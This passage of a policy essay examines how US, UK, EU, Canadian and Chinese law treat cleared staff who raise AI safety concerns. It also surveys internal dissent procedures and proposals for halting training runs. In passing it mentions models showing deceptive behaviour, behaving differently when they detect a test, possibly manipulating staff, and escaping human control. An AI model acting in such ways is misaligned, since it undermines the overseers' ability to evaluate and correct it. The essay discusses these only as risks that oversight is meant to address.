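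If the wording is as close to that of S. 1792 as they suggest, the amendment would treat classified work the same way, even though it would be part of a defence law. Senators offer hundreds of amendments to the defence bill each year, and most never get a vote. The Senate does not appear to have adopted this one.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, is at an earlier stage. It is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. Section 113, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers", appears alongside sections on transparency and independent audits for frontier AI, which suggests it would protect company staff rather than government employees.

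Sayidali and colleagues call S. 1792 the strongest of the three proposals. They also praise the draft, though with more reservations, for features such as a reasonable belief standard and protection for reports inside and outside the company. Its sponsors can still change these features.

### The contractor bill

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, S. 4631, could help cleared lab staff more than any of the AI bills, although it is not about AI. It would amend sections 4701 and 4712, the two existing laws for contractors' employees. The Senate passed it without objection on May 21, 2026, and congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) reproduces the text.

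The bill would protect employees who refuse an order to break a law, rule or regulation related to a contract. It would also close a loophole that lets a company punish a whistleblower if an authorized government official directs it to. Officials would have no authority to request a reprisal, and an agency head could propose discipline for any who did. Companies could no longer use arbitration agreements to keep these cases out of court.

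The Senate version's most important change for classified work is that it deletes the subsections that exclude the intelligence community. The engineer who finds a fault while supporting the NSA could then complain to an inspector general and eventually sue the company, just as on an air force logistics contract. The bill also lists intelligence agencies among the bodies whose employees it protects, but it does so in a definition of contractors and grantees, so it is unclear whether it would cover the NSA's own staff.

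On July 20 the House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote. It would make most of the same changes to the U.S. Code but leave both intelligence exclusions in place. The National Whistleblower Center's *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* (2026) says both versions would end the exemption, but the House version would not. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* correctly reports that the House bill does not cover intelligence contractors and that the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

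The House took up the Senate's bill on November 30. Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) lists the bill "as amended" but does not describe the amendment. The House may well have substituted its own July wording, which would restore the exclusions.

According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), the chair ruled that day that a voice vote had gone in favour. Representative Glenn Grothman, who had moved the bill, objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the question. Members often object this way to get a recorded vote, and it does not mean that Grothman opposed the bill. The House does not appear to have voted in the following days, so S. 4631 was not yet law in early December. If the House passes an amended version, the Senate must agree to it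 before January 3.

### State laws

The whistleblower section of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power over the employee or the problem. The report must concern a breach of SB 53's safety and transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk".

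California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues put it at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and prefer the lower threshold in S. 1792. A false safety log that could bring down one cargo plane would probably not meet California's threshold. SB 53's definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a model that could miss a missile attack on an overseas base might not qualify, even if hundreds of people could die.

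New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower section, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Separately from SB 315, Illinois's general whistleblower law has also covered such dangers since 2025. Neither general law requires the danger to be as catastrophic as California's law does.

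These laws offer little protection once federal secrecy applies. A state cannot authorise anyone to disclose federal secrets, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. If the engineer sent classified test results to California's attorney general, SB 53 would be no defence to a charge under section 793. SB 53 also seems to allow the engineer to report to a federal inspector general, but federal law already permits that.

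State employment laws generally do not bind federal agencies. They also may not bind a contractor at a laboratory on a federal enclave, since state laws often do not apply there if they were passed after the state gave up its authority over the land.

### The gap for a cleared lab employee

If Congress passed both S. 1792 and the Senate's version of S. 4631, an AI company's engineer supporting the NSA could report a dangerous model to a cleared supervisor or the NSA's inspector general, and sue the company if it retaliated. This would be a large improvement, but parties other than the company could still end the engineer's career.

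The NSA could revoke the engineer's clearance. Both bills mainly regulate employers, but a revocation is a government decision. The company could then say that it dismissed the engineer only because the job required a clearance. S. 4631 would forbid an NSA official from asking the company for a reprisal, but it does not clearly treat a revocation as such a request. The engineer would have to challenge the revocation inside the executive branch.

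Secrecy could also defeat the lawsuit. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, even in a case between private parties. A judge may dismiss the case if neither side can argue it fairly without that evidence. The engineer would want to show the jury the model's test results, which the government would most want to withhold.

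S. 1792's sponsors were concerned with nondisclosure agreements. In *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During a Starting Point Interview*, from Sen. Grassley's office, Grassley criticised agreements that stop people from coming to Congress, calling them "a way of covering up things that are wrong". The bill's ban on waivers would address that complaint for company agreements, but not for the government's standard secrecy agreement, because the criminal laws behind it would still apply.

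Groups supporting the bill argued, much as the "Right to Warn" signers did, that conduct can be dangerous before it is illegal. Grassley's office quotes their letter in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The argument applies equally to secret programs.

The sponsors of the House contractor bill gave no reason for keeping the intelligence exclusion, and neither member who spoke in the July debate mentioned it. One possible reason is that lawsuits could expose secret programs. Another is fairness between colleagues. Representative James Comer, a sponsor, told FedManager that contractors deserve "the same adequate protections federal employees have". But the NSA's own employees cannot sue over retaliation under section 3234, so the Senate's version might give contractors a better remedy than the officials who work beside them. This disparity seems a better reason to improve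 the officials' protection than to deny it to contractors.

Critics who want a stronger S. 1792 have mostly focused on commercial labs. Gitau and colleagues would extend it to outside evaluators, people who refuse unlawful orders, and reports of breaches of state AI laws. They would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. None of the amendments in their summary deals with classified information. If Congress accepted all of them, an uncleared researcher could warn the public as a last resort and keep their job, but a cleared researcher whose warning included classified facts could still go to prison.

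## How do other countries treat the same disclosures?

The usual standard for comparing national secrecy laws is the Tshwane Principles, a non-binding document that 22 organisations and academic centres published in 2013 after consulting more than 500 experts. Under the principles, a state should protect officials who report problems such as dangers to public health and safety, even if the information is classified. Officials should normally go first to their own organisation or an independent body. They may tell the public if that fails, or if there is a serious and imminent danger to life. A court should acquit an official whose disclosure did the public more good than harm.

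### The United Kingdom's Official Secrets Act

The UK's *Official Secrets Act 1989* covers information on security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime, whether or not anyone has marked it secret. Members of the intelligence services have the strictest duty. They commit a crime if they disclose, without lawful authority, anything about security or intelligence that they learned through their work, even if the disclosure does no harm. A minister can extend this duty to other people whose work is connected with the services by serving them a written notice, which lasts five years and can be renewed.

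For most other disclosures by officials and government contractors, prosecutors must prove that disclosing the information caused damage or was likely to. In defence cases, damage includes loss of life in the armed forces, harm to their capability and danger to British interests abroad. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten under the main American leak provisions.

David Shayler, a former officer of the domestic security service MI5, gave documents to *The Mail on Sunday* in 1997. He said he was exposing illegality and incompetence that put lives at risk. The trial judge ruled that the Act allowed no defence that a disclosure was necessary "to avert damage to life or limb or serious damage to property". In *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, agreed that he had no public-interest defence and held that the relevant sections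 were compatible with the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights.

Lord Bingham relied on three safeguards, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Official secrets and the powerful disinfectant* (2011). A worried officer could report to certain officials, or could ask for permission to publish and challenge a refusal in court. The Attorney General also had to consent to any prosecution. Lord Hope was less confident about the internal route, because the Act does not tell officials how to decide whether to authorise a disclosure. Since a later Supreme Court ruling, an intelligence officer who is refused permission must take the challenge to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears much of its evidence in secret.

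A jury convicted Shayler in November 2002, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison. The Court of Appeal had left open a narrow defence of necessity for acts to prevent imminent death or serious injury, though it saw no evidence to support that defence in his case. Katharine Gun, a translator at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, planned to use the defence after she leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegates before the Iraq war. Prosecutors offered no evidence against her in 2004, so no court ruled on whether it applied. A tester who leaked proof that a model would fail to detect missile attacks next month might have an arguable case, but a warning that AI could one day escape human control almost certainly would not meet the test.

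### Proposals for a defence and a commissioner

The Law Commission, an independent law reform body, began its *Protection of official data* project in 2015, when the government asked it to review the secrecy laws. Its final report, published in September 2020, made 33 recommendations, two of which would have changed whistleblowers' position considerably.

One of the Law Commission's proposals was an independent commissioner, set up by statute, to investigate wrongdoing that officials could not otherwise report without risking prosecution. The commissioner would have the power to compel cooperation and decide how much of the result to disclose. The Law Commission acknowledged that staff could already go to the police, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee or internal contacts. But it doubted that these would always investigate effectively, and asked how many bodies an official should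 have to approach in an urgent case.

The other was a public-interest defence. Defendants would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the public interest justified both telling the recipient and the manner of disclosure. Someone who released thousands of irrelevant files along with one alarming test result might fail the second requirement.

Some of the Law Commission's proposals were unfavourable to whistleblowers. In most cases against officials and contractors, prosecutors would have to prove a guilty state of mind, such as knowing that the disclosure would cause damage, instead of proving damage itself. The Law Commission also asked Parliament to consider longer sentences. It is unclear whether the commissioner could have investigated a lawful but dangerous AI deployment, since the proposal concerned "wrongdoing or criminality".

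Parliament adopted many of the espionage recommendations in the National Security Act 2023, according to the Law Commission's *Recommendations on espionage offences implemented in National Security Act 2023* (2023). It did not adopt the commissioner or the public-interest defence. The government's factsheet *Journalistic freedoms* says that reforming the 1989 Act was complicated and would have delayed new measures against hostile states. It also argues that foreign agents could exploit a public-interest defence to spying charges, because the evidence to disprove their claims might be too sensitive to use. The same difficulty could arise in a leak case, though judges can already close parts of a secrets trial to the public.

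The debate has not progressed since then. In a March 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis said the government was "not currently considering any legislative reform in this area". He pointed to the channels for members of the intelligence services, but these do not help the government's main group of AI testers, who work elsewhere.

### Staff of the AI Security Institute

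The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its employees are civil servants. Only some roles require security vetting, but the Official Secrets Act applies to all employees.

Whether a test result is protected depends on what it contains. A working method for breaking into computer networks would probably be covered, because publishing it could help people commit crimes. A result that an American agency had shared in confidence would probably also be covered if disclosing it would harm British interests abroad, and its confidentiality alone may be enough to prove that harm. A finding in GCHQ's possession could count as intelligence information. But a finding that a commercial model behaves differently when it detects a test might fall outside every category if it had no link to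 defence or intelligence, though a tester who leaked it could still lose their job.

The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 may protect that job. It added whistleblower rights to the Employment Rights Act 1996 that cover reports of danger to any person's health or safety. The danger must be happening or likely, whereas American law requires it to be "substantial and specific". An appeal tribunal has read "likely" as more probable than not, so most warnings about loss of control would not qualify. Workers who go to the press must meet further conditions, such as having already told their employer.

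The protection also does not apply if making the disclosure is a crime, so a tester who misjudges what the Official Secrets Act prohibits could lose the job and the right to contest the dismissal. Part XIII of the same employment law excludes staff of MI5, GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service MI6.

If managers at the Institute left a dangerous result out of a report to ministers, a tester could complain under the Civil Service Code, which forbids misleading ministers, and then go to the independent Civil Service Commission. If ministers had read the result and chosen to do nothing, the tester would probably have no breach to report.

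The Institute does publish some bad news itself. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that the Institute disclosed "novel and potentially deceptive" behaviour by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Its directors also wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which his office published the next day. A junior tester has no such access and depends on managers who are willing to use their own.

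### The European Union

EU member states punish leaks under their own laws, which differ. Germany's criminal code, for instance, does not treat facts that violate the country's free democratic order as state secrets. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. It also protects some public disclosures, including those about a breach that risks irreversible damage. But Article 3 leaves national security to the member states and does not affect laws that protect classified information, so the directive gives a cleared engineer no right to reveal it.

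The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. Article 87, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, applies the whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. Nobody can breach the Act through a system it excludes, so Article 87 does not protect people who report concerns about such a system.

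Under Article 87 of the EU AI Act, an employee could safely report that a commercial general-purpose model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, employees can report through a confidential channel to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, and protection against retaliation would begin on August 2, 2026. The AI Office aims to say within 14 working days whether it can handle a report and to give feedback within three months. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so an employee who finds a danger early may not have a breach to report.

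Suppose a company in Paris sells one model to hospitals and a modified version to the army. An engineer who finds a fault in the army's version could not send the classified results to the AI Office, but could report the fault if they reproduced it in the hospital version without using anything secret. This would not work if the military modifications had caused the fault.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and also covers the United Kingdom, offers more general protection. At a press conference in 1996, a Romanian intelligence employee named Constantin Bucur revealed what he believed was illegal telephone tapping, after a member of the parliamentary oversight committee told him to go public. A Romanian court gave him a suspended prison sentence. In 2013 the European court held that this violated his freedom of expression, partly because the official channels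 were unlikely to work. The judgment, which came more than ten years after Shayler's case, gives a British defendant a better argument than Shayler had. But Bucur won 15 years after his conviction, and he was exposing suspected illegality, which an AI tester often cannot do.

### Canada's public-interest defence

Canada is the only one of these three jurisdictions with an express public-interest defence for intelligence staff. Section 15 of the *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* provides the defence to people "permanently bound to secrecy", mainly current and former staff of certain intelligence and security bodies, who reveal particularly sensitive operational information. Without this defence, they face up to 14 years in prison.

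The defendant must meet these conditions:

1. The purpose was to reveal a crime under federal law that the defendant reasonably believed someone had committed, was committing or was about to commit while working for the government.
2. The defendant had first told the head of their organisation or, if that was not practical, the Deputy Attorney General, and given them all the relevant information.
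3. If no answer came within a reasonable time, the defendant had then told the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog, and waited a reasonable time again.
4. The public interest in disclosure outweighed the public interest in secrecy. The court considers the seriousness of the crime, the harm done and whether the defendant revealed more than necessary.

Defendants can skip the second and third steps if the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm. That exception would suit the researcher whose model might miss missile attacks in three weeks, but the researcher must still reveal a crime. Deploying an unreliable model is not normally a crime, and neither is breaking an agency's own test rules. The defence therefore excludes most warnings about AI, however grave or urgent.

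Nobody appears to have used the defence successfully. In the best-known trial under the Act, a jury convicted Cameron Ortis, a senior police intelligence official, in 2023 of passing secrets to people under investigation. Ortis mainly argued that he had the authority to do so. There have been too few prosecutions to tell whether courts would apply section 15 generously.

Canada's ordinary whistleblower law for public servants covers a "substantial and specific danger" to life, health or safety. It leaves out the armed forces and the main intelligence agencies, which must set up their own procedures.

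### China

China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets took effect on May 1, 2024. People in posts that involve state secrets need approval to travel abroad, and officials can refuse it if they think the trip would endanger national security. When these people leave their posts, they must return secret materials and enter a "declassification period", during which the state restricts where they may work and whether they may leave the country. The revision also requires them to still keep the secrets after the period ends.

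The revised law also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but would have some adverse effect if it leaked. An embarrassing AI test report could easily fit that description. American rules at least forbid officials to classify information just to avoid embarrassment, though the ban is hard to enforce.

In China, leaking state secrets is punishable by up to seven years in prison, and sending them abroad by up to life in prison or, in the most serious cases, death. The law has no public-interest defence. In 2015 a court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years, later reduced to five, for sending an internal Communist Party document to a foreign website. Staff can complain to their superiors or to the party's discipline inspectors, but neither is independent of the party.

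There is little evidence about AI researchers in particular. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that the AI company DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel. Both relied on unnamed sources. The reports are plausible because China already restricts travel by officials and other people who know secrets, but they do not show how many researchers are affected or whether the travel limits had anything to do with safety.

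Chinese scientists can discuss AI risk in general terms. Several prominent ones have signed international statements on catastrophic risks, and official policy documents mention loss of control. We can't infer from this how the state would treat someone who described a dangerous military model. No such case is publicly known. Staff may stay silent, officials may listen to them privately, as Soviet leaders did for years with Sakharov, or the state may hide such cases.

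### Comparison with the United States

| | Is public interest a defence to leaking secrets? | Can an independent body receive them? | Would an AI safety warning fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Inspectors general can, though the President can remove them | Probably, for a documented fault; probably not for a general warning about loss of control |
| United Kingdom | No | Only on some subjects, such as surveillance powers | Yes for a likely danger to people, if the disclosure is not a crime; intelligence staff have no such protection |
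| European Union | Depends on the member state | Depends on the member state; the AI Office handles AI Act breaches but has no special right to secrets | Yes for a commercial model that breaches the AI Act; no for a purely military one |
| Canada | Yes, for certain staff who reveal a crime | Yes, the review agency | Only if the danger involves a crime, for the defence to apply |
| China | No | None known | No protected category is known |
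| Tshwane Principles | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a danger to public health and safety |

The United States has comparatively good official channels. An American engineer can take classified test results to an inspector general, while the British government has declined to create a similar office for officials generally. But the United States is the harshest of the democracies in punishing ordinary leaks to the press, because its sentences are long and it allows no public-interest defence.

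Copying Canada's defence would not help American AI staff much, because it covers only disclosures about crimes. A defence that followed the Tshwane Principles would also cover disclosures about dangers. Even then, a tester would have to decide whether to leak before knowing if a court would agree that the danger was real, and the evidence needed to persuade the court might still be secret.

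## How could cleared staff raise safety concerns without leaking secrets?

A public-interest defence would help an engineer only after a leak. Most other proposals try to get a warning to someone who can act on it while keeping the facts secret. How far these proposals should go depends partly on how good the reasons for secrecy are.

### The case for strict secrecy

A leak about AI could give away more than a leak about most weapons. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have enough chips, whereas they would still have to build an aircraft from stolen plans. A safety warning reveals much less than the weights do, though it could still help an adversary make the model fail.

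Leaks are also irreversible, whereas the government can still publish a report that it wrongly kept secret. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg point out that when many people can each take a harmful step alone, someone is likely to take it by mistake, even if they all mean well. Suppose 30 people know a secret that would do great harm if it leaked, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that the public must hear it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figure would differ, but the risk generally grows with the number of people who know.

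Judge Wilkinson argued in the Morison case that Congress and officials accountable to the President should decide what becomes public. Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, takes this objection to leaking seriously in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). A leaker is unelected and may be trying to win a policy fight. If the leaker is also anonymous, readers cannot judge that motive or find out what the leaker left out.

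### How secrecy hides mistakes

Sagar nevertheless doubts that official oversight works well. Judges tend to accept officials' predictions of harm because they lack the expertise to dispute them. Lawmakers can't ask about a program they have never heard of, and because they supervise programs in secret, voters can't tell how well they do it. Sagar concludes that unauthorised disclosures are often the most effective check on abuse, partly because officials who fear exposure behave better.

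Sagar would excuse a leak if it reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear evidence, poses no disproportionate threat to public safety and discloses no more than necessary. The leaker should also come forward by name. These conditions suit leaks about misconduct better than leaks about danger. The researcher whose model may miss missile attacks could meet most of them but not the first, because the manager who approved the model acted lawfully.

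Legal scholar David Pozen explains in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) why governments condemn leaks but punish few of them. Senior officials often plant secret information in the press to promote a policy or test reactions to it. If the government punished every real leak, readers would know that any unpunished story was a plant and would stop trusting it. Pozen also thinks leaks make the public more willing to accept a large secrecy system, because people expect to hear about the worst abuses eventually.

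Leaks are a weak safeguard for AI. The leaks officials tolerate come largely from senior people with political reasons to talk, not from engineers with test results. A program with 30 staff is also less likely to leak than a war involving thousands of officials, so its managers have less reason to fear exposure.

The arguments for secrecy are strong against publishing a model's weights or a working method of attack, but weak against sharing a warning with other people who have clearances. Requiring everyone's agreement can also block valid warnings. If three managers must approve a warning in turn, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly stopping it, it gets through only about half the time.

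People who want to protect secrets should therefore want good official channels too. Aftergood (2010), in *Can Whistleblowers Be Protected?*, argued that the government has an interest in giving staff a fair hearing so that they don't feel they must go outside. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, similarly told a House task force that whistleblowers go to the media instead of Congress when official channels are weak. That fits Beri and Baker's finding that whistleblowers tend to turn to outsiders as a case goes on.

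### Existing procedures for technical dissent

Some agencies let staff formally dispute a decision without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. This suits AI staff, whose warnings often concern lawful decisions. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* (2020) distinguishes procedures that only report a disagreement to leaders from those that also aim to resolve it.

| Procedure | Who may use it | What it covers | What happens to the dissent |
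|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), differing professional opinion | Staff and contractors | Established technical, legal and policy positions | A panel reviews it and a senior manager decides; only staff can appeal |
| Energy Department, differing professional opinion | Staff and contractors | Technical concerns about environment, safety and health | A panel reviews it and a senior manager decides; contractors can appeal too |
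| State Department, Dissent Channel | Directly employed US citizens | Foreign policy | The Secretary's policy planning staff usually reply within 60 days, but nobody has to resolve it |

The NRC created its process in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. The NRC (2023) set out the steps in a directive:

1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with a manager first.
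2. If that fails, the employee submits a form that explains the agency's position, their own view, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course. An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to act as a surrogate, who submits the form and relays messages.
3. The official who runs the program screens the form and may arrange a meeting to settle the matter quickly.
4. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list that the employee may supply. Panel members should have no authority over the employee and, as far as possible, no part in the disputed decision.
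5. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, examines records, interviews people and writes a report. It can consult outside experts, such as scientists at a national laboratory.
6. The head of the responsible office, or a deputy, decides and gives reasons. The panel's conclusions are not binding.
7. An employee who disagrees can appeal to the agency's top career official or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

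Staff can include classified information if they handle it properly, and they keep their separate right to go to the inspector general or Congress. The main weakness is that the head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision.

The process has also been slow. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, and the 2023 directive set a target of 135 business days. In March 2026 the agency cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). A separate "nonconcurrence" process, for decisions still in draft, now has a target of 11 to 15 business days. The NRC ranks each dissent by its importance to safety and gives more resources to the serious ones. This reflects a view, shared by Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025),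 that agencies should hear differing views without letting them take up disproportionate resources.

Under the new targets, the researcher with three weeks before deployment could get an answer just in time, while the decision was still in draft. But ranking dissents is especially risky in AI because staff and managers often disagree about how serious a danger is, and a manager who ranks a warning as minor has already settled much of that disagreement.

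An answer to a safety concern also matters less if the agency goes ahead in the meantime. NASA usually puts a disputed decision on hold, although a manager can proceed by accepting responsibility for the risk. An AI program could sensibly copy this rule, since a named person would then be accountable for the choice to proceed.

### Do staff use these procedures, and what happens to them?

Dissent has changed some NRC decisions. In 2019 an employee objected to the agency's position on reactor fuel, appealed after an initial rejection, and got the agency to clarify its policies. The official who heard the appeal thanked the employee for improving public safety.

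Such cases are rare because few people use the process. POGO counted an average of just over three differing professional opinions and almost 15 nonconcurrences a year from 2010 to 2018. Former senior officials at several agencies suggested that this may be because staff feel comfortable disagreeing informally. Surveys of NRC staff also point to fear. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that only 15% would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion.

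In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had submitted a differing professional opinion reported some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes an earlier survey of people who had used the nonconcurrence process. Three-quarters said they received worse performance reviews afterwards, and a quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. These groups were small and described their own treatment, but the inspector general confirmed several of the complaints about reviews.

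Taking a dispute to Congress can lead to a criminal referral. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent congressional offices an unclassified report on the danger to a reactor if a dam upstream failed. His superiors went to the inspector general, who referred Criscione to the Justice Department for alleged computer fraud. Prosecutors declined to charge him, and he kept his job.

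The Energy Department's process is the most relevant to AI because the department's laboratories do both AI research and secret weapons work. Under the department's *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues* (2011), employees should try routine processes first. A manager who wants to reject the review panel's recommendations must get approval from a senior department official, which is a stronger check than the NRC's. However, the first decision-maker may be a manager at the contractor that runs the laboratory, and the panel may have only one member.

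The department has been reluctant to punish contractors that retaliate against whistleblowers. Department officials told GAO (2016) about a subcontractor that lost its work after reporting safety concerns. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say*, the department had penalised contractors for retaliation only three times in 20 years, once with just a stern letter. A laboratory employee might therefore get a fair technical hearing and still lose their job.

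The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, partly because leaks were increasing. Diplomats have generally used it only five to ten times a year. The department's inspector general found that Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, had retaliated against two subordinates who used it in 1994. She received a reprimand but kept her post.

The Dissent Channel can't guarantee confidentiality or influence. In 2017 more than a thousand staff signed a memo against President Trump's travel ban, and it leaked. The White House press secretary said they "should either get with the program or they can go". Congress may not see a memo either. In 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger refused to give a House committee a dissent in which the diplomat Thomas Boyatt had criticised American policy on Cyprus. He persuaded the committee to accept a document that mixed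 Boyatt's words with other material.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes the NRC's process as the best model for a government project to build AGI. The project would have to resolve technical dissent, not just record it. Internal auditors could serve on the panel, contractors could use the process, and a surrogate could represent anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. The surrogate would help less in a small team, where a manager can probably guess who complained.

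Anyone on a technical team who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run without waiting for a panel. The employee would contact a designated senior colleague, who would stop the run. While on duty, that colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt in writing to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

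Hastings-Woodhouse worries that someone with the power to halt a training run could use it to sabotage the project while claiming to be concerned about safety. Requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour would limit the damage. If 500 people each stopped a run for one hour a year, the project would lose about three weeks. Alternatively, staff could be allowed only to request a halt, which the compliance or risk team would review quickly. That might be too slow if a model could escape human control within hours, a possibility that experts dispute. Since an hour's delay does little harm, letting staff halt a training run immediately seems worth the risk. Switching off a system that soldiers already rely on is different, because it could lead to deaths.

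A board of technical experts would have the final say on whether training resumed. Congress would give it legal power to approve or block training at a new scale and the use of new models for the project's own research. Before each major stage, developers would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. By contrast, the physicists on the 1945 Scientific Panel could only advise, and the Energy Department can still reject recommendations from its outside nuclear safety board, though it must respond to them.

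Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategy to others, but admits that the two overlap. Under that limit, the board might have little control over a missile-warning model that the military had decided to use. Its members would also need protection from dismissal, or a President who wanted faster progress could replace them.

The design also includes stronger whistleblower protections. The contractor laws cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks may be hard to prove for AI. Congress could instead protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. A researcher then would not have to show how likely a loss of control was, or when it might happen. But someone who thinks all advanced AI is dangerous could use this test to justify almost any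 report. Congress could limit this by defining a catastrophic incident and by protecting classified reports only if they go to people allowed to receive them.

### Cleared evaluators and an AI whistleblower office

Panels of project staff may share the project's assumptions and depend on its managers for promotion. Outside evaluators with clearances would address this. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members and auditors from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Some commercial labs already give evaluators extensive access. But in a secret program, the government would control the evaluators' clearances and decide which compartments they could enter. If officials ignored their findings, the evaluators could not warn the public either.

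Inspectors general may also lack the expertise to judge a dispute over AI tests. A whistleblower office for AI could solve that problem. Beri and Baker propose an office for the AI industry that would accept anonymous tips, protect the people who send them and pay rewards, perhaps 10% to 30% of any penalty. It would also advise people who are unsure whether to report. If its staff had clearances, they could tell an engineer which people may lawfully hear a classified concern before the engineer tells the wrong person. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly suggests a special inspector general, like the one who oversaw reconstruction in Afghanistan, with technical expertise.

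Some of these features would not transfer well to secret work. Government programs would normally pay no fines, so the office could not use fines to fund rewards, and a tip sent over a classified network would probably leave a record of the sender. The office might also reject warnings about lawful deployments, because Beri and Baker designed it to find breaches of AI rules. Congress would need to let it investigate dangers that break no rules as well.

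### Congress, the courts and a defence for leakers

POGO criticises the rule that intelligence staff must go through an inspector general and alert their agency before taking an urgent concern to Congress. Direct access to the intelligence committees would stop a Director from delaying a complaint, as happened with the one about Tulsi Gabbard. Staff could brief cleared committee aides in a secure room without taking documents home. But few lawmakers or aides could judge a technical argument about a model, and a committee cannot order an agency to switch a model off. It can question officials at once, but cutting a program's funding or changing the law would normally take longer than three weeks.

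POGO also wants Congress to overturn *Egan*, the ruling that keeps outside boards from reviewing the merits of a clearance decision. Court review would make it harder for an agency to punish an employee for a report by revoking their clearance. Even if judges are poor at predicting who will keep a secret, they could decide the narrower question of whether the agency would have revoked the clearance if the employee had said nothing. This would protect the engineer's career, but it wouldn't require anyone to fix the model, and the case could last for years.

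A public-interest defence would help people who leaked because every official channel had failed. Unlike Canada's, it would have to cover serious dangers as well as crimes to be useful for AI. A jury could then apply Sagar's other conditions by asking whether the evidence was clear and whether the defendant revealed more than necessary. The defence could not undo harm from the leak, and an engineer would still have to guess how a jury would decide. It would work best alongside a fast official channel. Prosecutors could then ask why the defendant had not used it, and an engineer who had tried it would have a much stronger case.

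### Staff interviews under an international agreement

All these reforms depend on the government that runs the program. If countries agreed to limit advanced AI, foreign inspectors might also want to question the program's staff. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three involve hardware, such as devices that monitor chips. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence gathering.

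Inspectors who interview staff could learn of a training run that a government had concealed from other countries and perhaps from its own legislature. Such interviews need little new technology and have precedents in arms control. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of interviews depends on how well staff can lie. A government could coach its engineers or choose loyal ones for secret work. Lie detectors might help inspectors but are open to abuse.

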